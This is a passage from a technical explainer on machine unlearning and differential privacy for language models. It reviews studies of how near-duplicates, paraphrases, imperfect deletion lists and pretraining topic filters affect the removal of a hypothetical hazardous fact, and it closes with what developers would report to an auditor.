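To find out where the remaining completions came from, the researchers picked a few at random and searched the original data for text within 20 edits of each. They found near-duplicates every time. Many of the passages follow templates, such as a sentence that a genealogy site repeats for every surname. A model that has seen the sentence with many other surnames can complete it for a deleted one. In other cases, shorter fragments of the passage had survived the filter.

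As the filters got stricter, more of the remaining completions were predictable text, such as counting in Roman numerals. GPT-2 XL, an older model trained on different data, could also complete a growing share of them. So missed copies do not explain the whole 40%. The researchers found no case in which a model produced a deleted passage in a more creative way.

The difference between these causes matters for hazardous content, because a near-duplicate of the halvorite sheet would supply halvorite's melting point, while a template page about another alloy would not. The experiment measured only word-for-word completion, so it doesn't show how many facts survived in the retrained models.

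Liu and colleagues also showed that people can construct training data to make a model complete a passage the data doesn't contain. But they drew their conclusion about unlearning from the ordinary data. Even the retrained model, the standard for most unlearning methods, could still produce text that somebody had asked to remove.

### Retrained image classifiers

Small image classifiers take much less compute to retrain, so researchers can choose exactly which copies stay. For *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues built three datasets of 500 images each. Every dataset included three target images and five copies of each target with some blocks of pixels blacked out. They retrained a classifier without the target images, then tried to reconstruct them from the new model's parameters.

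After the researchers deleted the target images, the reconstructions still looked much like them if altered copies stayed in the training data, but not if the dataset had contained no such copies. Deleting the copies as well solved the problem. The resemblance faded as the researchers removed more of the images most similar to a target, and it was largely gone after they removed five. On a dataset of clothing pictures, removing the five similar images lowered accuracy by only 0.5% compared with removing the target alone.

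Xu and colleagues describe this as a failure of retraining because they take unlearning to mean removing all of a record's influence, including the influence it shares with similar records. Measured against the retraining baseline, the deletion was perfect, but the list of records to delete was too short. The datasets were tiny, and a model trained on 500 images can memorise a large part of them, so the experiment is weak evidence for the size of the effect in bigger models.

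Copies can also mislead someone checking whether data was deleted. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Data Duplication* using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their training data contained two matching sets of images, each with a small visual marker. A model trained on marked images learns to assign anything with the marker to a chosen class, so an owner can test whether a model was trained on their pictures.

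Before any deletion, the model responded to the marker 99.98% of the time. After the researchers retrained it without one of the two marked sets, it still responded 99.96% of the time, as expected, because the other set was still in the data. An owner who ran this test would wrongly conclude that the developer had ignored the request, and Ye and colleagues warn that somebody could exploit this to accuse an honest developer. The marker is therefore not a valid test of deletion when copies may exist.

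A second test, based on ordinary accuracy, gave weaker evidence. After the researchers deleted 600 images, the retrained model classified 72.2% of them correctly, compared with 67.8% of separate test images. The researchers attribute this gap to the copies that remained. But the model classified 86.5% of those copies correctly, so the deleted images can't have been identical to them. When the researchers deleted 2,000 images, the gap disappeared, with 67.8% correct on the deleted images and 68.0% on the test images.

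They also tried two methods that take less computation and change the trained model directly. Adding noise to the parameters left the response to the marker at 99.98%. Fine-tuning the model on wrong labels for the listed images cut the response on those images to about 1%, but accuracy on test images fell from 69% to 12%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

### Approximate unlearning when paraphrases remain

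Because retraining is expensive, most experiments on large language models use approximate unlearning, which alters the trained model without proof that the result is close to the retraining baseline. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the model worse at predicting the listed text. Developers often combine it with ordinary training on other text to limit the damage to the model's other abilities.

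Xu and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They took 50 question-and-answer pairs from a public safety dataset and had a language model reword each pair 50 times. They fine-tuned the models on all of these plus 2,450 unrelated items, and then unlearned one of the original 50 pairs, leaving its 50 paraphrases in the training data.

They scored the models by how much the wording of their answers overlapped with the original answers. For every method but one, the score on the paraphrased questions fell after unlearning but stayed above its level before fine-tuning, so the models had kept some of what they learned. The remaining method damaged the model so badly that it could no longer answer properly. The unlearned item itself was also easier to recover when its paraphrases were in the training data, although a few results for one model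 showed the opposite.

This may be partly due to the methods' second objective. Six of the eight methods also trained the model to keep its behaviour on the remaining data, which by the researchers' definition includes the paraphrases. This training would help preserve the answer that the first objective was meant to remove.

Some of the knowledge can survive even when the training data contains no paraphrases. In another test, the researchers trained the model only on the original items, unlearned them, and then asked the reworded questions. The scores again fell only part of the way. When the researchers added several new paraphrases of the target to the deletion list and added random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, the overlap dropped to about its level before fine-tuning.

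### Facts that occur often

If unlisted copies protect a fact, common facts should be harder to unlearn than rare ones. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) tested this with 10,000 invented biographies. The researchers trained small models (20 million to 210 million parameters) on data in which one group of people had ten times as many biographies as the others. Training went through the data 100 times, so even the rarer biographies appeared many times.

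The deletion list contained only questions and answers about the people, such as where somebody worked, and none of the biographies. After gradient ascent, the smallest model scored below 20% on these questions, both for people with many biographies and for people with few. But it could often still name the employer when given the beginning of a biography, and its accuracy on this test was about 20 percentage points higher for the people with more biographies. Larger models lost the ability to answer the questions but kept even more of the biographies.

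So a test that uses only questions can make unlearning look equally successful for both groups. One method, which trains the model to reply "I don't know", changed almost nothing except how the model responded to questions, and left biography completion above 98% for everybody.

Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data anyone can search. They used facts about capital cities and book authors, and assorted questions from Wikipedia. For each fact, they counted how often its two names occurred within 200 tokens of each other. The common facts were at least 100 times as frequent as the rare ones.

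For the same loss of general performance, the model forgot fewer of the common facts. When it did stop giving the right answer, it still scored at least 99% on a true-or-false version of the question. But real facts differ in more than frequency, and a country's capital may be easier to remember than an author for other reasons. The invented biographies avoid this problem, so they are better evidence that repetition is responsible.

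Results on a benchmark called DUET are more complicated. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) ranked facts by popularity, measured by the number of Wikipedia pages linked to the things they mention. They compared the original Llama 3.1 8B with a version they had fine-tuned on all the facts. The table shows how closely each model's answers matched the correct ones before and after unlearning the most or least popular 5% of facts about cities. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with training on facts to keep. Negative preference optimisation treats the listed answers as examples of bad responses.

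| Model and facts | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | Negative preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rare | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Original, popular | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Fine-tuned, rare | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned, popular | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

In the original model, unlearning improved the answers about popular facts. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that it worked like extra training on familiar material. Some of the improvement may also come from the model learning the expected answer format, because the score compares wording and the original model had not been trained to answer questions of this type.

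In the fine-tuned model, all three methods lowered scores on popular facts more than on rare ones, which doesn't fit the idea that popular facts are simply harder to erase. But unlearning popular facts also lowered the score on other facts by 0.14 to 0.26, while unlearning rare ones lowered it by less than 0.06. Popular facts were therefore harder to remove selectively. All these figures come from a single learning rate, and link counts are only a rough guide to how many training documents state a fact.

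### When an imperfect list is good enough

In other experiments, approximate unlearning worked surprisingly well with a poor deletion list. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used WMDP, a benchmark that tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions and includes texts for unlearning it. They damaged these texts in various ways, then applied negative preference optimisation and representation misdirection to Zephyr-7B, an open model. Representation misdirection trains the model to produce random activity in one inner layer when it processes listed texts, and the same activity as before when it processes other texts.

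In one version, the researchers masked random tokens in every text. Unlearning worked about as well as with the full texts until roughly 30% of the tokens were masked, and clearly got worse beyond that. In another, they had the model rewrite each text in different words, which made little difference, even when the rewriting also embedded a hidden statistical watermark. General knowledge, measured with a standard exam-style test, was about the same in all versions.

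Wang and colleagues attribute this to the few words that carry most of each text's meaning. These words drive the unlearning, and enough of them remain after masking or rewriting. A list containing only a paraphrase of the halvorite sheet might therefore work nearly as well as one containing the sheet itself.

However, the list in this experiment was incomplete only in that each text was missing some of its words, whereas a person who finds 600 of the 1,000 halvorite pages leaves out whole documents. It is also unclear which of the WMDP texts Zephyr had trained on, because Mistral, which trained the underlying model, has not published its data. The list described a topic to suppress, and its texts were not necessarily training records.

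Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, found that paraphrases in the training data can make unlearning easier. They fine-tuned three open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on facts about invented people. One version of the training data described each fact once, and the other included three paraphrases of it. They then applied two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and subtracting the parameter changes caused by overfitting the model to the text listed for removal. The list contained either the training texts or new descriptions of the same facts.

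The researchers judged each combination by how quickly the model lost the targeted facts compared with the facts it was supposed to keep. Training on paraphrases gave an equal or better result in 44 of 48 comparisons when they tested wordings new to the model, and in 39 of 48 when they tested the original wordings.

The improvement was small. Training on paraphrases raised the average from about 0.60 to 0.63 on one of their two measures, where 0.5 means that the model loses targeted and other facts at the same rate and 1 would be perfect. This measure corrects for how well each model had learned the facts at the start, so it favours neither version, but it also leaves out a large difference between them. For one of the models, the average probability of the right answer to a newly worded prompt before unlearning was 0.68 after training on paraphrases and 0.47 after training on single descriptions.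 The model trained on paraphrases can therefore unlearn more efficiently and still retain more of the targeted facts.

In the same experiments, removing some facts about a person and keeping the rest became much harder when Wu and colleagues wove the facts into one longer text, and most scores fell to around 0.5. This limit is important for web pages, most of which state several facts. Scores improved when the researchers targeted everything about a person at once, or when each fact had its own sentence within the longer text. A page that mentions halvorite's melting point in the middle of a passage on its density and strength would be a difficult case.

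### How both sets of results can hold

The successful and unsuccessful experiments differed in the data they gave the unlearning methods. In Xu and colleagues' language experiment, the deletion list contained only one of 51 wordings, and most of the methods also favored preserving the other 50. Wu and colleagues left no descriptions of the targeted facts in the data to be kept. Wang and colleagues supplied a whole collection of texts on the topic and damaged only their wording.

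Approximate methods can affect texts that are not on the list because they act on the model's behaviour, and a model handles related texts in similar ways. If representation misdirection disrupts the internal activity that the 600 reposts of the halvorite sheet produce, it will probably also disrupt much of the activity that the paraphrases produce. The model may then stop giving the melting point even though 400 pages that state or imply it were never on the list.

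A procedure with a strong certificate cannot suppress a fact that unlisted pages still support. Suppose that the retraining baseline, trained on the other 400 pages, gives 1,347 °C in 99% of training runs, and that the altered model gives it in only 1%. The definition of certified unlearning requires 0.99 ≤ e^ε × 0.01 + δ. Leaving δ aside, e^ε must be at least 99, so ε must be at least about 4.6. The more thoroughly a method suppresses such a fact, the weaker its certificate must be. The dispute over correlated records therefore matters in practice, because guaranteeing a limit on one record's effect can conflict with limiting what the model reveals.

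Without a certificate, developers have to rely on tests, and a model that seems to have forgotten a fact on one test may still reveal it on another. Krishnan and colleagues' models could no longer answer questions about people whose biographies they could still complete. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger reported in 2024 that training models again on some of the facts targeted for unlearning also brought back other targeted facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on average, so most of the information had apparently stayed in the parameters. Suppression may still be useful because it makes hazardous answers harder to get, but nobody can state a bound on how much harder.

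### Knowledge that is supposed to stay

Spreading beyond the list is an advantage only if the aim is to remove the knowledge itself. DUSK ("Do Not Unlearn Shared Knowledge"), a benchmark that Wonje Jeung and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a model keeps knowledge that also appears in documents outside the removal request. In one of their examples, a newspaper asks for the removal of an article about an earthquake that Wikipedia also describes. The model should lose the article's phrasing and anything that only the article reported, but it should still know about the earthquake.

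The benchmark consists of sets of documents that describe the same subjects in different styles. Some facts occur in every set and others in only one. A method has to unlearn one set, and seven measures assess whether it removed what was unique to that set and kept what the other sets also support. Jeung and colleagues tested nine methods, and most could remove the wording, but they often failed to remove the deeper knowledge unique to the unlearned set without also damaging the shared facts.

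DUSK therefore requires the same behaviour as the retraining baseline. If the supplier of halvorite lists its data sheet for deletion for copyright reasons, a good method should leave the model's knowledge of the melting point intact, because 50 other authors give or imply it independently. If a safety team lists the same sheet because the melting point is dangerous, leaving that knowledge intact is a failure. The training data and the deletion list are identical in both cases, so no method can use them to determine which result the person wants.

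## Widening the protected unit or the deletion list

A safety team that wants to remove halvorite's melting point from the model needs more than a certificate for the pages it found. It can ask the developer to protect a larger unit than a single page, search harder for the missing copies, or have the whole topic removed before training. Each option helps with some kinds of copies, but all of them eventually require someone to recognise the relevant pages.

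### Counting one person's records as one

User-level differential privacy treats everything one person contributed as a single record. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, notes that the same approach works for groups of users or whole organisations.

*User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates why a person's records need joint protection. In one test on news articles, an attacker tried to tell whether a planted user's documents were in the fine-tuning data. The attacker scored 77% with 100 documents per user, on a scale where guessing gives 50%, but did hardly better than guessing with five. Capping each record's gradient without adding noise made no difference.

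Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, compare two ways to provide this protection:

- Example-level sampling keeps at most G records from each user and runs ordinary DP-SGD on them, with enough noise to cover any group of G.
- User-level sampling draws users at random in each step, averages the gradients of some of each user's records, caps that average and adds noise. A user with a thousand records can then move the model no further in one step than a user with one.

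If a single user had posted the halvorite data sheet 1,000 times, the posts would have no more effect under user-level sampling than a single page, because the average of 1,000 identical gradients is the same as one of them. This is much like deduplication, except that the developer only has to know who posted the pages.

Averaging also helps when a user's records differ. Their gradients partly cancel out, so the developer can set a lower cap and add less noise. Exact copies don't have this advantage because their gradients all point the same way. Charles and colleagues conjecture that if each user has K records, example-level sampling needs at most K times as much noise, relative to the cap, as user-level sampling. They proved a weaker version for a single training step.

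They tested both methods by fine-tuning a 350-million-parameter model on 136 million Stack Overflow posts from 342,477 users. User-level sampling did at least as well as example-level sampling in every setting, and both improved on the model without fine-tuning. With example-level sampling, the best cap on records per user was close to the median number of records per user. Records above the cap go unused, so much of the data from heavy contributors is left out. In *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, Ganesh and Charles (2025) add that user-level protection needs significantly more noise than protection for single records, and that the problem gets worse as models grow.

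In a second test, on 708,241 news articles, Charles and colleagues treated each web domain as a user. They calculated the noise as if there were ten times as many domains as the data contained, so the stated ε is only useful for comparing the methods. Such a unit would cover all the halvorite pages on one website. But if 600 sites repost the data sheet, the copies belong to 600 units, and the group bound has to cover all of them.

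### The price of covering k copies

A developer who can't group the copies into one protected unit can add enough noise to protect any group of k records. Scaling laws for private training give a rough estimate of how this noise affects the model. They predict its loss, which is its average error in predicting text, from quantities such as model size and the amount of data.

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, using 18 noise levels. They used the results to predict the lowest achievable loss for different values of ε and numbers of people, with each person contributing one sequence of 512 tokens. *VaultGemma* describes scaling laws that build on this framework.

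In their predictions, increasing the number of people tenfold lowers the loss about as much as making ε 16 times as large. For example, the predicted loss is 1.66 both for 100 million people at ε = 4 and for 10 million at ε = 64. Eight such pairs in their results agree to within about 5%.

We can use this pattern to estimate a model's loss when the guarantee covers k copies. With tight accounting, a group's ε grows almost in proportion to its size, so giving every group of k records an ε of 1 requires a per-record ε of about 1/k. The table assumes a billion people. Its first row is McKenna and colleagues' prediction, and the others extend the pattern to values of ε below 1. The last column converts the loss into the number of equally likely words that would leave the model just as uncertain.

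| Copies covered, k | Per-record ε | Predicted loss | Equally likely words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.36 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.66 | 5 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 2.26 | 10 |
| 64 | 0.016 | 2.81 | 17 |
| 256 | 0.004 | 3.73 | 42 |
| 1,024 | 0.001 | 4.62 | 101 |

Covering a handful of copies makes the model only tolerably less useful, but covering the 1,000 halvorite pages would leave it barely useful. These estimates are rough because they come from small models of an older type and the lower rows are extrapolations.

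More data could make up for the noise, but keeping the loss at 1.36 while covering 1,024 copies would take about 300 times as much, or 300 billion sequences. At 512 tokens each, that is about 12 times as much text as VaultGemma's training data. A larger crawl would also contain more halvorite pages, and if their number grew in proportion to the corpus, the extra copies would cancel most of the benefit. More computing power doesn't solve the problem either, since McKenna and colleagues found that beyond a certain point it hardly lowers the loss unless ε or the amount of data also increases.

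Chua and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they fine-tuned a small model on the Enron emails. Without privacy protection, using up to ten emails per sender instead of two lowered perplexity, another measure of prediction error, from 23.0 to 19.5. With each sender's emails protected as a unit at ε = 1, perplexity fell only from 35.7 to 35.2, because the noise needed to cover ten emails cancelled nearly all the benefit of the extra text.

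### Why authors have boundaries and facts don't

Training data usually comes with a label, such as an account name, an email address or a web domain, that lets a trainer group records by author. When the label is missing, the trainer has to use another unit. Chua and colleagues had no author names for a collection of book summaries, so they protected each book instead.

Labels can also handle records that concern several people. In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) attribute each email to its sender and all its recipients, because a secret about Bob may appear in emails he received as well as in those he sent. They then train on a subset in which nobody appears in more than a set number of emails, adding enough noise to mask that many emails. Finding the largest such subset is computationally intractable in general, but a simple greedy method did well in their tests.

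In principle, a developer could treat facts the way this method treats people. The developer would label each halvorite page for the melting point, the density and every other fact it states, then train on at most ten pages per label. But no such labels exist, and creating them would mean reading every page.

The privacy proof would also need changes. Ganesh and colleagues choose their subset without looking at the text of the emails, and their guarantee depends on this. A label for a fact comes from the text, so rewriting one page could change its labels and therefore which other pages are chosen.

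User-level privacy limits what a model learns from any one person's data but lets it learn what many people's data have in common. If each protected unit instead contains every page with a particular fact, that fact appears in no other unit. Even with perfect labels, a strong limit on every unit would therefore stop the model from learning any facts, including that Paris is the capital of France. A developer could apply the limit only to a list of hazardous facts, but would again need to know which pages contain them.

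### Turning a request into a deletion list

Finding the pages to delete is itself a research problem. *What to Forget in Unlearning* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studies requests to stop a model from reproducing a song or book when the person asking doesn't know which documents contain it. Parts of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up", for instance, appear in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. In a corpus of about 10 billion tokens, the researchers found matching passages from the song in at least 147 documents. The median across all the works studied was 119 documents, though some matches were only five words long and could be coincidences.

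Some of the matching text can be older than the work itself. For example, about 20% of a recent song by The Weeknd consists of strings of seven or more words that were already in a corpus compiled before the song came out, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

Jha and colleagues built a benchmark called CleanSlate from 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. For each model, they chose up to 50 works that it could partly reproduce and used a search program to turn the request into a deletion list. They applied an unlearning method to that list, then counted the passages for which the model still gave the exact next 100 characters a probability of at least 1 in 1,000.

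The table compares two kinds of list, with results averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The search list comes from BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. The test list contains the passages that the benchmark uses for scoring, which no real developer would have. SimNPO is a simpler form of negative preference optimisation. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a version of itself that gives the listed words lower scores. RMU is representation misdirection.

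| List and method | Requested passages suppressed | Other passages suppressed | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search list, SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Search list, UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Search list, RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Test list, SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Test list, UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| Test list, RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

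UNDIAL suppressed nearly all the requested passages using the list produced by text search, so the search alone can't explain SimNPO's weak result with the same list. The main difficulty was suppressing only the requested text, because every combination that suppressed most of it also suppressed most of the text the model was supposed to keep.

Listing the exact test passages for deletion didn't solve this. Across all six models that Jha and colleagues tested with SimNPO, the method suppressed 99.4% of the requested passages but also 86.3% of those not requested, and it lowered general ability by an average of 5.5 points. They suspect that different works share supporting text in the training data, so suppressing one work affects others.

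CleanSlate tests recall of exact wording. With the search list and UNDIAL, the models lost most of the passages they could previously complete, but their accuracy on questions about the content of the songs and books fell by only 1.6 points. Removing the wording while leaving most of the factual knowledge suits a copyright request, but not a request to remove a hazardous fact.

### What imperfect recall leaves behind

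A search's recall is the share of relevant pages it finds. At 95% recall, a search for the 1,000 halvorite pages finds 950 and misses 50. The missed pages are unlikely to be a random sample. For example, a search that caught every duplicate, near-duplicate and paraphrase of the data sheet would find exactly 950 pages, and the 50 it missed would be the same-fact documents, including the laboratory report.

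If the developer leaves out the pages that the search found and trains on the rest with differential privacy, the group bound only has to cover the pages it missed. The table shows the largest share of models that could give the melting point, assuming that 1 in 10,000 would do so by chance and that δ is negligible.

| Recall | Pages missed | Limit at ε = 0.1 per page | Limit at ε = 1 per page |
|---|---|---|---|
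| 60% | 400 | none | none |
| 90% | 100 | none | none |
| 95% | 50 | 1.5% | none |
| 99% | 10 | 0.03% | none |
| 99.5% | 5 | 0.02% | 1.5% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.01% | 0.03% |

At ε = 0.1, raising recall from 90% to 95% turns a useless bound into a fairly strong one. At ε = 1, the bound becomes useless if the search misses more than nine pages. Without differential privacy, there is no bound unless recall is 100%, and the trivia results for the BLOOM model suggest that even ten missed pages can sometimes be enough for a model to learn the content.

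Recall is also hard to measure, since nobody knows how many relevant pages there are. Checking a random sample of the corpus won't help when only 1,000 pages out of ten billion are relevant. A common alternative is to run two different searches and compare the results. If one finds 900 pages, the other finds 800, and 758 are in both, the estimated total is 900 × 800 / 758, or about 950. Together the searches found 942 pages, so their recall appears to be 99%.

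This estimate assumes that the searches miss pages independently. If both rely on the data sheet's wording, neither can find the 50 same-fact documents. The real total is then 1,000, so the searches missed 58 pages rather than the estimated 8, and recall is 94%.

A developer could instead write test pages of each kind, hide them in the corpus and count how many the search finds. If the test pages resemble the real ones, this would at least reveal a search that misses every document stating the same fact.

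### Removing a topic before training

A developer can remove everything on a hazardous topic before training instead of searching for individual facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms.

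Their strong filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the data for a shorter final phase. A weaker version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents from the final phase and removed only 4.96% of that data. The classifier labelled nearly half the documents that the strong filter removed from that phase as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

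O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. The filtered models had about as little of this knowledge as models with the best safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

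The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Other researchers have typically undone existing safeguards within a few hundred steps. This suggests that filtering kept the models from learning much of the material, whereas unlearning often leaves it recoverable. However, the models could still use hazardous information that appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool.

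Anthropic also reported in 2025 that filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data lowered a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge without noticeably hurting its other abilities. The score fell only part of the way to chance.

A topic filter handles paraphrases and same-fact documents better than text matching because it doesn't compare pages with a known original. A list of terms about halvorite and its manufacture would probably catch both the data sheet and the laboratory report. The forum post about the furnace might contain only one of the terms and so pass the filter.

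Neither study gives an (ε, δ) bound. The evidence comes from tests, so it covers only the questions and attacks the researchers tried. A bound would also have to limit what a model can learn from documents the filter missed, and ordinary training doesn't limit this. A developer could get such a bound by filtering first and then training with differential privacy, so that the noise only has to cover the remaining copies. Filtering also can't help with an existing model unless the developer retrains it from scratch.

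### What to tell an auditor

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025). The guidelines arrange the factors to consider when judging a differential privacy claim in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describe common pitfalls, called privacy hazards. The factors include the unit of privacy, ε and δ.

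Repeated content calls for further details, which follow from group privacy and search recall and are not part of NIST's advice. A developer who tells an auditor that a model no longer depends on some hazardous content would need to specify:

- the protected unit, such as a sequence, a document or a website, and how many units the training pipeline can make from one page
- the largest group of units that the guarantee is meant to cover, with ε and δ for a group of that size
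- how many records were on the deletion list, and whether the developer retrained without them or used an approximate method
- how the developer searched for copies, and whether the search covered rephrased versions made by the training pipeline
- the estimated recall for each kind of copy, and the method behind the estimate

Suppose a developer states that ε is 0.1 for one document and 1 for any group of ten. The developer has retrained without 950 halvorite pages and estimates that its search found 95% of all such pages. The auditor can work out that about 50 pages remain, five times as many as in the stated group. For those 50 pages, ε is 5, so the developer should either report that figure or find at least 40 more pages and retrain without them.
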